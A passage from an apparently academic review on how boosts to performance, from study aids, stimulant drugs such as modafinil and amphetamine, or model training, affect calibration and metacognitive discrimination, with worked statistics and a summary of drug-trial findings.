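A capability boost can change a calibration score without changing how the subject assigns confidence. A student who writes 70% beside every answer but gets only 60% right is overconfident by ten points, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. If a study aid raises accuracy to 70%, ECE falls to zero and the student looks perfectly calibrated, despite having learned nothing about which answers are wrong. If a better aid raises accuracy to 80%, the student is underconfident by ten points and ECE returns to 0.10.

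These changes matter to anyone who reads the 70% as a probability, but they don't show that either aid affected how the student judged the answers. If a study reports only the change in overconfidence, readers can't tell whether confidence, accuracy or both changed.

Type-2 AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy, partly because of guessing. For example, a student might know 40 of 100 answers and guess the other 60 between two options, getting half of those right. The student reports 100% confidence in the known answers and 50% in the guesses. Accuracy is 70% and AUROC is 0.79. After a course, the student knows 60 answers and guesses 40. Accuracy is now 80% and AUROC is 0.88, although the student's self-knowledge was perfect both times. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that even an ideal judge can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so a subject who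 guesses less gets a better score.

Differences in accuracy can reverse a comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on classifying sentences as positive or negative with Mistral Medium on classifying sentences as spoken or written. DeepSeek had the higher AUROC, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio, which adjusts for task performance.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident and were more confident in their correct answers, but their resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting answers by accuracy, was about as low as the nonexperts'. Lower overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that someone has become better at spotting mistakes.

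### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977 for general-knowledge questions with two options, where overconfidence gave way to underconfidence at about 75% correct. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks but believe they did worse than others, and that the reverse happens on easy tasks. Two drug trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions if participants estimated their scores in one and their rank in the other.

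*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) measured the effect across 130 sets of results. Overconfidence fell by 7.2 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy when researchers had picked the questions, and by 5.3 points when they had drawn them at random from a defined field, such as all the countries of the world. If a boost to accuracy followed the same pattern, a ten-point gain would cut overconfidence by five to seven points without any improvement in self-knowledge. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from comparing different tests taken by different people.

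Overconfidence usually falls as accuracy rises. If a boost raises both, the result is stronger evidence of harm because it goes against this pattern. If accuracy rises and overconfidence falls, that alone is not enough to show that the boost improved self-knowledge. If a supposed boost lowers accuracy, the usual pattern is enough to predict more overconfidence.

### How much of the effect is an artefact

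Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that random error in judgements can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and the subject has a 60% chance of getting each hard question right and a 90% chance on each easy one. The subject knows the right percentage for each question but writes down the other one a quarter of the time. Average confidence is then 67.5% on the hard questions and 82.5% on the easy ones. These reporting errors alone make the subject look 7.5 points overconfident on the hard questions and 7.5 points underconfident on the easy ones.

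If we sort the same answers by stated confidence, those marked 90% are right 82.5% of the time and those marked 60% are right 67.5% of the time. The subject now seems overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

Juslin and colleagues add two more causes. The first is the limits of the confidence scale. When confidence runs from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the answers right can't appear underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't appear overconfident. The second is luck, because the number of right answers is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. If four people all have a true accuracy of 75% and report 75% confidence, two might get lucky, score 80% and look underconfident, while the other two get unlucky, score 70% and look overconfident.

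Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each additional ten points of accuracy. After them, it fell by only 2.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed that almost any subject will display the effect. Let $a$ be accuracy on a test and $c$ average confidence on it, with standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_c$ across many tests and a correlation of $r$. Then

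$$\operatorname{cov}(a,\;c-a)=s_a\,(r\,s_c-s_a)$$

The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between accuracy and overconfidence, so it appears whenever $r\,s_c$ is smaller than $s_a$, where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and accuracy and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are their standard deviations. A subject who ignores the questions shows the effect, because $r$ is zero. So does a subject whose stated probabilities are all exactly right, because luck makes accuracy vary more than confidence does. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use the effect to learn how people arrive at their confidence.

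Some psychologists dispute that overconfidence is mostly an artefact. Harvey (1997) argues that some of it remains even with representative questions, and that those who attribute it to regression seem to define overconfidence differently. Whether the cause is psychological or statistical, overconfidence can change when accuracy does, so a before-and-after comparison has to account for the change in accuracy.

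Luck is most misleading when researchers ask who benefited from a boost. If the people whose accuracy rose most also became less overconfident, luck alone could explain the result. Juslin and colleagues describe a remedy that Klayman and colleagues devised, in which the questions are split into two halves. To apply it to a boost, researchers would measure the gain in accuracy on one half and the change in overconfidence on the other.

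### What each design rules out

Asking the same questions before and after the intervention rules out a difference in difficulty between the two tests. But people may remember the questions, so researchers can prepare two equally hard sets and have half the participants start with each.

Using the same questions before and after doesn't hold accuracy constant. Looking only at questions the subject got wrong both times doesn't solve this problem, because confidence in those wrong answers can rise even if calibration stays perfect. For example, if a perfectly calibrated subject's chance of being right rose from 50% to 70% on every question, its average confidence in the answers it got wrong both times would also rise from 50% to 70%.

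A staircase holds accuracy constant by adjusting difficulty during the test. In a common version, the task gets harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. Difficulty settles where the chance of two right answers in a row is 50%, so $p^2=0.5$ and accuracy, $p$, is about 71%. *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance* (Hauser, Allen and colleagues, 2017) used a staircase to keep accuracy level while testing the effect of propranolol, a beta-blocker, on discrimination. Because a staircase makes the questions harder whenever skill improves, it can show whether discrimination differs at equal accuracy, but not whether someone on the drug would be overconfident at work, where nobody adjusts the difficulty.

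Staircases also inflate discrimination scores, because they mix easy and hard trials. In an extreme example from *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019), half the trials are impossible and half are obvious, so accuracy is 75% and anyone can see which answers to doubt. The paper also reanalyses a staircase experiment in which 31 people judged the contrast of visual patterns. Using all the trials, instead of only those at each person's most common difficulty, raised AUROC by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.18. The inflation was greater for people who faced a wider range of difficulty. A stimulant that steadied attention might narrow that range, which would lower the discrimination score without changing self-knowledge. The paper recommends using one level of difficulty or scoring each level separately.

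In a drug trial, a placebo rules out the effects of expecting help. A crossover trial gives each person both the drug and the placebo, on different days and in random order. This cancels out lasting differences between people, including the tendency of some people to be surer than others about everything. But practice or traces of the drug from the first session can affect the second. Trials with separate groups avoid this problem but need more people.

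A placebo works only if participants can't tell it from the drug, and they may recognize a stimulant by a racing heart or sudden alertness. Researchers should therefore ask participants which they think they took. Hauser and colleagues asked after the experiment and found no sign that their participants knew. But someone who answers after the test may guess "drug" because the test seemed to go well, so it helps to ask before the test too.

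The nearest equivalent for a language model is comparing successive checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in one training run. This avoids the differences in architecture and earlier training data that confuse comparisons between unrelated models. A series of checkpoints can also show whether calibration changes at the same time as accuracy. Cacioli tested two versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model answered 48% of trivia questions correctly and the instruction-tuned version 58%. For the base model, token probability removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right, compared with 26% for the tuned one. On a second set of questions, the tuned model was slightly ahead, at 16% to 15%, so the two versions show no consistent loss of discrimination. Even a long series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, and another run might turn out differently.

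Researchers can also match questions on accuracy after the test. With a language model, they can ask each question many times to estimate the chance of a right answer. They can then compare the questions the earlier version gets right 70% of the time with those the later version gets right 70% of the time. They should use one batch of answers to sort the questions and another to score confidence, or luck will distort the result.

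Question sets matched for accuracy can still contain different kinds of questions. Juslin and colleagues compared sets on which people were 65% accurate. Overconfidence averaged ten points when researchers had picked the questions and five when they had drawn them at random. One explanation is that hand-picked sets contain more trick questions, which attract confident wrong answers.

Testing on questions unlike the training data also guards against error, because a model that has trained on many similar questions may be accurate and well calibrated on those but overconfident on others. Similarly, a person who learns on a hard test to lower every confidence estimate by ten percentage points may be underconfident on an easy one.

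Researchers can use measures that adjust for accuracy by calculation instead of controlling it by design, but none is perfect. In a large collection of experiments with people, Guggenmos found that the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. A small fall in the M-ratio after a large gain in skill may therefore reflect only this trend. Making four models' answers more random lowered their accuracy, but for three of them it hardly changed the information measure that Cacioli uses for open questions.

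### Why a correlation can shrink

Some studies ask people to rate their own performance and then correlate the ratings with their scores. This correlation depends on how much the scores vary, a problem called range restriction. Suppose a drug helps weak performers more than strong ones, so that scores end up closer together. The correlation will fall even if people judge themselves as well as before.

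Let $r$ be the original correlation and $u$ the new standard deviation of performance divided by the old one. If the line relating self-ratings to performance stays the same, and so does the scatter of ratings around it, the new correlation is

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

To see why, set the original variance of the ratings to 1. Performance accounts for $r^2$ of it and scatter for the remaining $1-r^2$. Multiplying the spread of performance by $u$ changes the first part to $r^2u^2$ and leaves the second alone. The new correlation is the square root of the share that performance now explains. If $r$ is 0.6 and the spread of performance halves, $r'$ is

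$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.36+0.09}}=0.35$$

A researcher who ignored the narrower spread might report that the drug had badly damaged self-knowledge. This problem affects a 2025 pilot study discussed in the section on stimulant drugs. Researchers can undo the restriction by putting the observed correlation into the same formula with $1/u$ in place of $u$.

Range restriction also affects comparisons between measures. Rahnev notes that a measure's reliability depends partly on how much people differ, so a precise measure can look unreliable in a group of similar people. A correlation between estimated and actual scores also can't reveal a general bias, because it would be perfect even if everyone overrated their score by 20 points.

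### How many answers or people are needed

Single answers say little about overconfidence, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. For a reasonably well calibrated subject who is right 70% to 75% of the time, the difference between confidence and outcome has a variance of about 0.2. With $n$ answers before the boost and $n$ answers to different questions after it, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{0.4/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be 2.8 times its standard error. For a five-point change, this gives

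$$n=0.4\times\left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2\approx1{,}250$$

So the comparison needs about 1,250 answers each time, before and after. With only 100 each time, the standard error is 6.3 points, which is bigger than the change. Repeating the same questions helps if the subject tends to make the same mistakes. If the differences between confidence and outcome correlate at 0.5 across the two tests, about 630 questions are enough. Detecting a change in discrimination takes more data, about 1,800 answers each time for a fall of 0.05 from an AUROC of 0.70 at 70% accuracy.

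These numbers are easy to reach with a language model. Drug trials have to combine answers from many people, and the drug may not affect everyone equally. Suppose its true effect on overconfidence varies between people with a standard deviation of eight points. In a crossover trial where each person answers $m$ questions per session, the number of people needed is

$$N=\left(0.08^2+\frac{0.4}{m}\right)\times\left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2$$

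This gives 52 people if each answers 40 questions per session, and 33 if each answers 100. Even with 1,000 questions each, the trial needs 22 people, because more questions don't reduce the differences between people. Separate groups require far more people. If overconfidence varies between people with a standard deviation of ten points, each group needs 76 people answering 100 questions each, or 152 people in total.

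### Four verdicts

With thousands of answers, a trivial change can be statistically significant. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter, for example five points of overconfidence or 0.05 of AUROC. Servajean and Servajean set a margin of this kind and count a difference as real if its whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin, negligible if the interval lies within it, and inconclusive if the interval crosses it. Under this rule, 1,250 answers before and 1,250 after give an 80% chance of confirming a true ten-point increase in overconfidence against a five-point margin. If the true increase is exactly five points, the result will nearly always be inconclusive.

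Applied to a capability boost, the rule leads to four verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Calibration lost | Average confidence is further from accuracy than before, in either direction, by more than the margin |
| Discrimination lost | Discrimination fell by more than the margin, at matched accuracy or on a measure that adjusts for accuracy |
| Neither lost | Any worsening of calibration or discrimination is smaller than the margin |
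| Cannot tell | The interval crosses the margin, or the comparison is unsound |

The comparison is unsound if the questions, the scoring or the way confidence was collected favoured one condition, or if a drug trial had no placebo. Collecting more answers cannot correct these faults.

Researchers should also compare expected calibration error (ECE), using the same bins and the same number of answers. They should report whether confidence rose too much or did not rise as much as accuracy. Temperature scaling, a simple correction to a model's probabilities, can often repair calibration but cannot restore lost discrimination.

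If accuracy has risen but AUROC has fallen by more than the margin, that is enough to conclude that discrimination is lost. If both have fallen, the drop in accuracy may fully explain the drop in AUROC. A boost can damage both calibration and discrimination, or clearly damage one while the evidence on the other is inconclusive.

In the worked example from the section on scoring, overconfidence rose by ten points and AUROC by 0.015. With 100 answers before and 100 after, the 95% interval for the change in overconfidence runs from −3 to 23 points, so the verdict is "cannot tell". With 2,000 answers each time and the same percentages, the interval would run from 7 to 13 points, and the verdict would be "calibration lost". There would be no sign of lost discrimination, because the interval for the change in AUROC would run from −0.02 to just under 0.05 and resolution would be unchanged.

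## Stimulant drugs: what the trials found

A stimulant trial can show how improved cognitive performance affects calibration only if the drug improves performance, and in rested, healthy adults the improvement is small. In *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, Kredlow, Keshishian and colleagues (2019) pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses of modafinil in adults who were not short of sleep. The average effect was about g = 0.10, where g is the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Pooled trials of methylphenidate found an effect of about 0.21, which would move the same person to the 58th percentile, and trials of d-amphetamine (dextroamphetamine) found no overall effect.

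The drugs help tired people much more than rested people. Van Cutsem and colleagues kept their eleven student pilots awake overnight and gave them ten-minute tests in which they pressed the space bar as soon as a signal appeared. In the morning, before taking anything, the pilots reacted in about 325 milliseconds. At four the next morning, they averaged 383 milliseconds on placebo, with 12 lapses (responses slower than half a second) per test, and 333 milliseconds on modafinil, with three lapses. The difference in reaction time between placebo and modafinil is about 0.8 standard deviations. Modafinil mostly stopped the pilots from getting worse, and did not make them faster than they had been the morning before.

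A trial in rested people may therefore have almost no performance gain to study. If their confidence rises anyway, that is a side effect of the drug and isn't evidence of what happens when people get better at a task.

### Amphetamine

Military doctors first raised the problem in a 1947 British report based on experience with soldiers in the Second World War. According to *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts*, they reported that people on amphetamine usually rated its effects more highly than the experimenter did. In 1964 Smith and Beecher tested this with a calculus exam in a double-blind trial, in which neither the participants nor the staff knew who had the drug. Participants overestimated their performance on placebo, and did so significantly more on amphetamine.

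Smith and Beecher had found the opposite in swimmers four years earlier. Amphetamine made the swimmers pessimistic about their times, while the sedative secobarbital made them optimistic. But amphetamine might make a length of the pool seem to take longer, so the pessimism may have had little to do with confidence.

*Drug Effects Upon Cognitive Performance Under Stress* (Hurst and Weidner, 1966), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes a more thorough test. Forty-eight students came to the laboratory on five Wednesday evenings and took, in a balanced order, 10 mg of d-amphetamine, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, secobarbital, a placebo or nothing. Each evening they did a fast memory task for 42 minutes and then an hour of sums, with cash bonuses for high scores. After each task they estimated what percentage they had got right.

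On the memory task, the students scored 51.6% on the higher dose of d-amphetamine and 48.5% on placebo, a statistically significant difference. They estimated their scores at 45.4% on the drug and 43.1% on placebo, so they underestimated themselves by 6.2 and 5.4 points. In the hour of sums, they got 191 right on the drug and 175 on placebo. They worked faster on the drug, while their accuracy stayed at about 92%. They underestimated that accuracy by 7.3 points on the drug and 8.9 on placebo.

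Neither change in the gap between estimate and score was significant, but a trial can miss a real effect. Hurst and Weidner give an F-ratio for each task, which compares the differences between the five conditions with random error. From these ratios we can calculate a 95% interval for the drug's effect on the gap, which is about −4.4 to 3.0 points on the memory task and −1.7 to 4.8 points on the sums. Both intervals lie within the five-point margin suggested in the previous section, so these students got better at two tasks without a meaningful loss of calibration. One estimate per task isn't enough to show whether their discrimination changed.

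The students also had little idea of what they had taken. They called d-amphetamine a stimulant on 27 of 95 evenings and the placebo a stimulant on 6 of 48, so expectation probably had little influence on this result. An earlier experiment in the same report suggested that expectation can matter. Hurst and Weidner hid the drugs in coffee and gave everyone an empty capsule either before or after the memory task. Students who took the capsule beforehand underestimated their scores by 4 points, and those who took it afterwards by 10. This six-point difference may have been a fluke, because taking a placebo instead of nothing made a difference of only about one point in the five-evening trial.

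A year later the same laboratory got a different result. In *The effects of amphetamines upon judgments and decisions*, Hurst, Weidner and Radlow (1967) gave 93 students a placebo and two forms of amphetamine on separate occasions, at a dose of about 14 mg for a 70 kg person. The students took a test of mathematical reasoning and rated how well they had done. They also made decisions that paid according to the accuracy of those ratings, to test whether they believed any inflated ratings they gave. The drugs did not significantly change the test scores, but they raised the students' ratings and shifted the paid decisions in the same direction. Greater willingness to risk money might explain the change in decisions, as noted in the section on scoring, but not the higher ratings.

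The 1966 and 1967 trials used nearly the same doses, so the tasks may explain why their results differed. Hurst and Weidner already suspected that the task strongly affects how a drug distorts self-appraisal, though they couldn't say which features matter. One guess is that people can follow plausible reasoning to a wrong answer without noticing, but usually know when they have failed to remember something. Both trials that found inflated ratings used mathematics, which fits this guess. But people can also get simple sums wrong without noticing, and the 1967 trial was nearly twice as large, so it could have detected a smaller effect.

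In the 1967 trial, ratings rose without a significant gain in scores, while in the 1966 trial, scores rose and calibration did not worsen. If better performance damaged calibration, calibration should have worsened in the 1966 trial rather than the 1967 one.

The trial of mixed amphetamine salts, sold as Adderall, found a similar mismatch between feeling and performance, but it addressed a different question. Its 46 participants took 20 mg or a placebo, completed a range of cognitive tests, then rated how much the pill had helped or hurt them. On a scale where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant some improvement, the average rating was 55.2 on the drug and 50.3 on placebo. People who felt more helped had not improved more; the correlation between perceived and actual benefit across the tests was −0.06.

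This is a false belief about the pill's effect rather than overconfidence in particular answers. Ratings also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 15 points on the drug and 4 on placebo, so many participants felt a definite effect, and for some it was probably a bad one. The drug may have helped some people and not others. On three of the tests, including word recall, participants who had started in the weaker half did better on the drug, while those in the stronger half tended to do worse. But with so many comparisons, a few such patterns could arise by chance.

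Researchers can also look for misplaced confidence by testing for false memories. In *Psychoactive drugs and false memory*, Ballard, Gallo and de Wit (2011) gave volunteers 10 or 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo and tested them with lists of related words. People tend to "remember" words that fit the theme of such a list but weren't on it. If the drug made people trust their memories too much, they should have accepted more of these words. The drug improved their memory for words they had studied but didn't significantly change the number of false memories.

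### Modafinil

The strongest evidence that a stimulant can improve performance and damage calibration comes from giving modafinil to sleep-deprived people. Baranski and Pigeau kept people awake and working for 64 hours on either 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo. Participants judged visual patterns and did difficult mental addition, and the researchers compared how well participants thought they were doing with how well they did.

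The performance of people on placebo fell sharply as the hours passed, but they judged it about as accurately as before. People on d-amphetamine judged their performance accurately throughout. Those on modafinil overestimated theirs, especially two to four hours after a dose.

The hard-easy effect can't easily explain the modafinil group's overconfidence. It predicts more overconfidence when accuracy falls, so the overconfidence should have appeared mainly in the placebo group, whose performance suffered most. The d-amphetamine results also make it hard to attribute the overconfidence to the performance boost itself. According to Van Cutsem and colleagues, earlier research had found that modafinil and d-amphetamine keep sleep-deprived people about equally alert. If regaining lost performance were enough to make people overconfident, both drugs should have had that effect.

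The groups were probably small. The experiment appears to be the one reported in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (Pigeau, Naitoh and colleagues, 1995), which had 41 military participants, or about 14 per treatment. Under the previous section's power assumptions, groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of more than ten points. The overconfidence on modafinil must have been fairly large to show up, and d-amphetamine could have caused a smaller, undetected amount.

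In *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (2004), Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues then tested a similar dose in 18 people who had slept normally. Each person took modafinil on one occasion and a placebo on another, and was tested before the dose and 90 and 180 minutes after it. Participants rated their confidence after every answer on two tasks and judged their overall performance on four. Modafinil made them less tired, more motivated, quicker to react and more vigilant, but it didn't improve their mental addition.

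Participants' confidence in individual answers was well calibrated on both modafinil and the placebo. When they judged whole tasks, they leaned towards overconfidence on modafinil, but not significantly. A trial with 18 people would probably not detect a shift of less than about seven points, even with 100 answers per person in each session, so these results are stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one. The two kinds of judgement may differ because people can assess a particular sum by thinking about it, but may judge the last hour partly by how they feel.

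*Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* relied on general judgements of this kind. Sixteen people stayed awake overnight twice, took 300 mg of modafinil or a placebo in the small hours, and drove a simulator two hours later. On modafinil they kept to their lane better, but their speed control, their reactions and how often they left the road improved less. They also thought they had driven better, which was partly true. The paper suggests that the drug may have made them overconfident on short trips. The test fell at the start of the two-to-four-hour period in which Baranski and Pigeau saw the most overconfidence, but a general rating of one's driving can't be compared directly with centimetres of lane drift, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in confidence was excessive.

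Not every trial points the same way. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite one in which modafinil left people's confidence unchanged.

### Did modafinil make the student pilots overconfident?

Van Cutsem and colleagues concluded that their pilots overestimated themselves on modafinil. The pilots did the reaction test ten times with each treatment. Before each test they marked how well they expected to do on a line from "poorly" to "extremely well", and afterwards how well they thought they had done. On placebo, slower reactions went with lower ratings (the correlation was −0.35 for the predictions and −0.47 for the ratings afterwards). On modafinil, neither correlation was significant.

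The average ratings are more relevant here because a correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too highly. After the tests, the pilots rated themselves higher on modafinil than on placebo, and they had done better. Averaged over the ten tests, they reacted in 327 milliseconds on modafinil and 356 on placebo, and 88% of their responses fell in the target range, compared with 77% on placebo. But no particular mark on the rating line corresponds to a reaction time of 327 milliseconds, so the data can't show whether the pilots rated themselves too highly. Their predictions before the tests did not differ significantly between modafinil and placebo at any hour.

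The missing correlation might still mean that modafinil made the pilots worse at telling good performances from bad ones. But the drug also made their performance more uniform, which, as Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge, left less variation for the pilots to notice. The range-restriction formula from the previous section can estimate how much this would weaken the correlation.

Each treatment produced 110 tests, ten from each of eleven pilots. Combining the average and standard deviation published for each hour gives an overall standard deviation in reaction time of 57.5 milliseconds on placebo and 34.9 on modafinil, so the ratio $u$ is 0.61. If the pilots judged themselves just as well on the drug, the correlations should have shrunk to

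$$\frac{-0.35\times0.61}{\sqrt{1-0.35^2+0.35^2\times0.61^2}}=-0.22\qquad\frac{-0.47\times0.61}{\sqrt{1-0.47^2+0.47^2\times0.61^2}}=-0.31$$

With 110 independent tests, any correlation stronger than about 0.19 would be statistically significant. The narrower range would weaken both correlations considerably, but they should still have exceeded that threshold.

However, the 110 tests were not independent, because a fast pilot tends to be fast every time and a modest one tends to give low ratings every time. Suppose that a pilot's reaction times correlate at 0.8 from one test to another and their ratings at 0.5. Those figures are only guesses, but they show the size of the problem. The number of independent tests that would carry the same information is

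$$\frac{110}{1+(10-1)\times0.8\times0.5}\approx24$$

With 24 independent tests, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.40 to be significant. Only the −0.47 on placebo would reach that. The −0.35 on placebo and both expected correlations on modafinil would fall short. A trial this small could easily have found a significant correlation on placebo and none on modafinil even if the drug had no effect on self-knowledge. The rule in the previous section therefore classifies the result as "cannot tell".

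The blinding also failed, since all eleven pilots correctly identified after the trial which treatment was modafinil. They had expected a benefit from both treatments, but if they recognized the drug during the tests, that could have raised their ratings.

Before each test, the pilots also said whether they felt safe to fly. They felt unsafe on 7% of occasions on modafinil and 15% on placebo, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their reactions were faster on the drug, so they may have been right to feel safer, but the trial did not measure how well they flew at those times.

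### Drugs that separate performance from self-knowledge

Most stimulant trials measure average confidence but not discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two trials of non-stimulant drugs show that a drug can change how well people recognize their mistakes without a matching change in how many they make.

Hauser and colleagues gave 20 people the beta-blocker propranolol, 20 people amisulpride and 20 people a placebo. Propranolol blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, and amisulpride blocks some of those for dopamine. The participants saw a cloud of moving dots for a quarter of a second, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and marked their confidence on a sliding scale. A staircase procedure, which adjusted the difficulty to each participant's performance, kept accuracy about the same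 in all three groups.

Discrimination, measured by type-2 AUROC, was 1.26 standard deviations higher on propranolol than on placebo, while average confidence did not differ significantly. People on propranolol were as sure of their right answers as people on placebo, but less sure of their wrong ones. The difference in discrimination is very large, but each group had only 20 people, and significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. The trial couldn't measure calibration because its confidence scale had no percentages.

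Amisulpride had no detectable effect on discrimination. The direct comparison between propranolol and amisulpride narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so these results don't establish that self-knowledge depends on noradrenaline but not dopamine. Hauser and colleagues also warn that nobody knows whether the two doses had equally strong effects on the brain.

The clearest report of a trade-off is *Dopamine is a double-edged sword* (2019), a study of haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks the same family of dopamine receptors as amisulpride. Participants who had earlier learned a set of pictures recognized more of them while the drug was active, but their confidence suffered when they judged a picture to be new. Brain scans suggested this was because activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to dopamine, rose at all levels of confidence instead of tracking them.

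Haloperidol improved memory performance but worsened one part of self-knowledge, and only for one kind of answer. This fits the general suspicion that boosting performance harms self-knowledge, but haloperidol is not a typical enhancer. Amisulpride affected neither performance nor discrimination in the dots task, so the trade-off may be specific to memory, to haloperidol or to the dose.

The best evidence on how stimulants affect discrimination comes from Doss, Samaha and colleagues, in *Unique Effects of Sedatives, Dissociatives, Psychedelics, Stimulants, and Cannabinoids on Episodic Memory*. They reanalysed confidence ratings from ten placebo-controlled data sets covering 28 drug conditions, and used statistical models to separate memory from people's insight into whether their memories were accurate. Stimulants improved this insight when they were active during learning and recall, but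 worsened it when they were active after learning, while the brain was storing the memories. This dependence on timing is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stimulants damage insight.

### Why a drug might change confidence

Mood may explain why people on modafinil leaned towards overconfidence about whole tasks but not about single answers, since someone in a good mood might look back on a test more favourably. Stimulants can improve mood without improving performance. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that the drug increased wellbeing but had no effect on a wide range of cognitive tests, although many participants were already near the maximum score for attention.

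The 1966 naval report is a problem for this explanation. Hurst and Weidner's students filled in a mood checklist between the two tasks. They were significantly more elated and less tired on 15 mg of d-amphetamine than on placebo, and somewhat bolder, yet their estimates of their scores did not rise relative to their actual scores. Better mood is evidently not always enough to cause overconfidence.

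Tired people know that sleepiness slows them down, so they may judge how well they are working by how alert they feel. If a drug relieves sleepiness more than it restores performance, they could overestimate their performance. The results from the student pilots provide some support for this. Some pilots gained more speed from modafinil than others did, and these differences were very stable from test to test, with a reliability of 0.90. The drug's effect on how sleepy each pilot felt was much less consistent, with a reliability of 0.19, so feeling unusually awake would have been a poor guide to how much the drug was helping.

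The timing in Baranski and Pigeau's trial also fits. Modafinil levels in the blood peak two to four hours after people take it, close to when overconfidence was greatest. In the pilots, the benefit to performance first became clear six hours after the first dose, when lack of sleep was starting to affect them. Confidence may therefore depend on the drug level, and the benefit on how much people need sleep. But d-amphetamine also keeps people awake, and the people who took it in the 64-hour trial judged their own performance accurately, so alertness can't be the whole explanation either.

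**Noradrenaline** may explain changes in discrimination. One theory is that it raises neural gain, making strong signals in the brain stronger and weak ones weaker. This may help someone choose between left and right, but it discards detail they need to judge how good the evidence was. Another theory is that a surprise, such as a mistake, releases a burst of noradrenaline that interrupts brain activity and erases the evidence before the person can use it to rate their confidence. Hauser and colleagues think propranolol could improve discrimination by preventing either kind of loss. The second theory fits their data a little better, because the drug mainly changed confidence in wrong answers. But propranolol also acts on the heart, and people may use bodily signals such as a racing pulse to judge how sure they are.

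No trial described here has directly tested whether stimulants that raise noradrenaline, as amphetamine does, make discrimination worse. Doss and colleagues found that it improved during learning and recall, which suggests that they may not. A loss of discrimination also wouldn't explain the overconfidence on modafinil, since people can become worse at spotting their mistakes without becoming surer on average.

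The evidence on dopamine is the least consistent. Haloperidol improved recognition and impaired confidence in one kind of judgement, while amisulpride did neither. In another study, a drug that increased dopamine activity raised both performance and confidence. Hauser and colleagues point out that this study did not hold accuracy constant, so the rise in confidence may just reflect the better performance.

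### The trials compared

Only the modafinil group in the 64-hour trial clearly combined better performance with overconfidence. Scores also rose in the same trial's d-amphetamine group and among Hurst and Weidner's students, but their calibration did not worsen. These results support the claim that *some* boosts harm calibration in people, though the evidence of harm comes from one small trial. They also count against the claim that a boost must harm calibration.

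| Trial | Did performance improve? | Did confidence rise? | Did the gap change? | Did discrimination change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurst and Weidner: d-amphetamine, rested | Yes | Slightly | No, by less than five points | Not measured |
| Hurst, Weidner and Radlow: amphetamine, rested | No | Yes | Yes, towards overconfidence | Not measured |
| *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects*: Adderall, rested | No | Only belief in the pill | Not measured | Not measured |
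| Baranski and Pigeau: modafinil, 64 hours awake | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards overconfidence | Unclear |
| Baranski and Pigeau: d-amphetamine, 64 hours awake | Yes | In step with performance | No | Unclear |
| Baranski and colleagues: modafinil, rested | Speed and vigilance only | Not clearly | No for single answers, unclear for whole tasks | Unclear |
| *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving*: modafinil, one night awake | Partly | Yes | Possibly, on short trips | Not measured |
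| Van Cutsem and colleagues: modafinil, one night awake | Yes | Yes, after the test | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Hauser and colleagues: propranolol, rested | Held constant | No | Not measured | Yes, better |
| *Dopamine is a double-edged sword*: haloperidol | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Worse for pictures judged new |

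## Information, practice and AI assistance as aids to human performance

Stimulants change people's mood and alertness as well as their performance, so a drug trial can't easily show whether the better performance itself makes people overconfident. More information, practice and better tools can also raise performance. If gains in performance damage calibration in general, these aids should damage it too.

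### More information

In Stuart Oskamp's classic experiment, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read a young man's life history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, each with five options, and gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Between the first instalment and the last, accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, not much better than guessing, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Overconfidence therefore grew from 7 to 25 percentage points.

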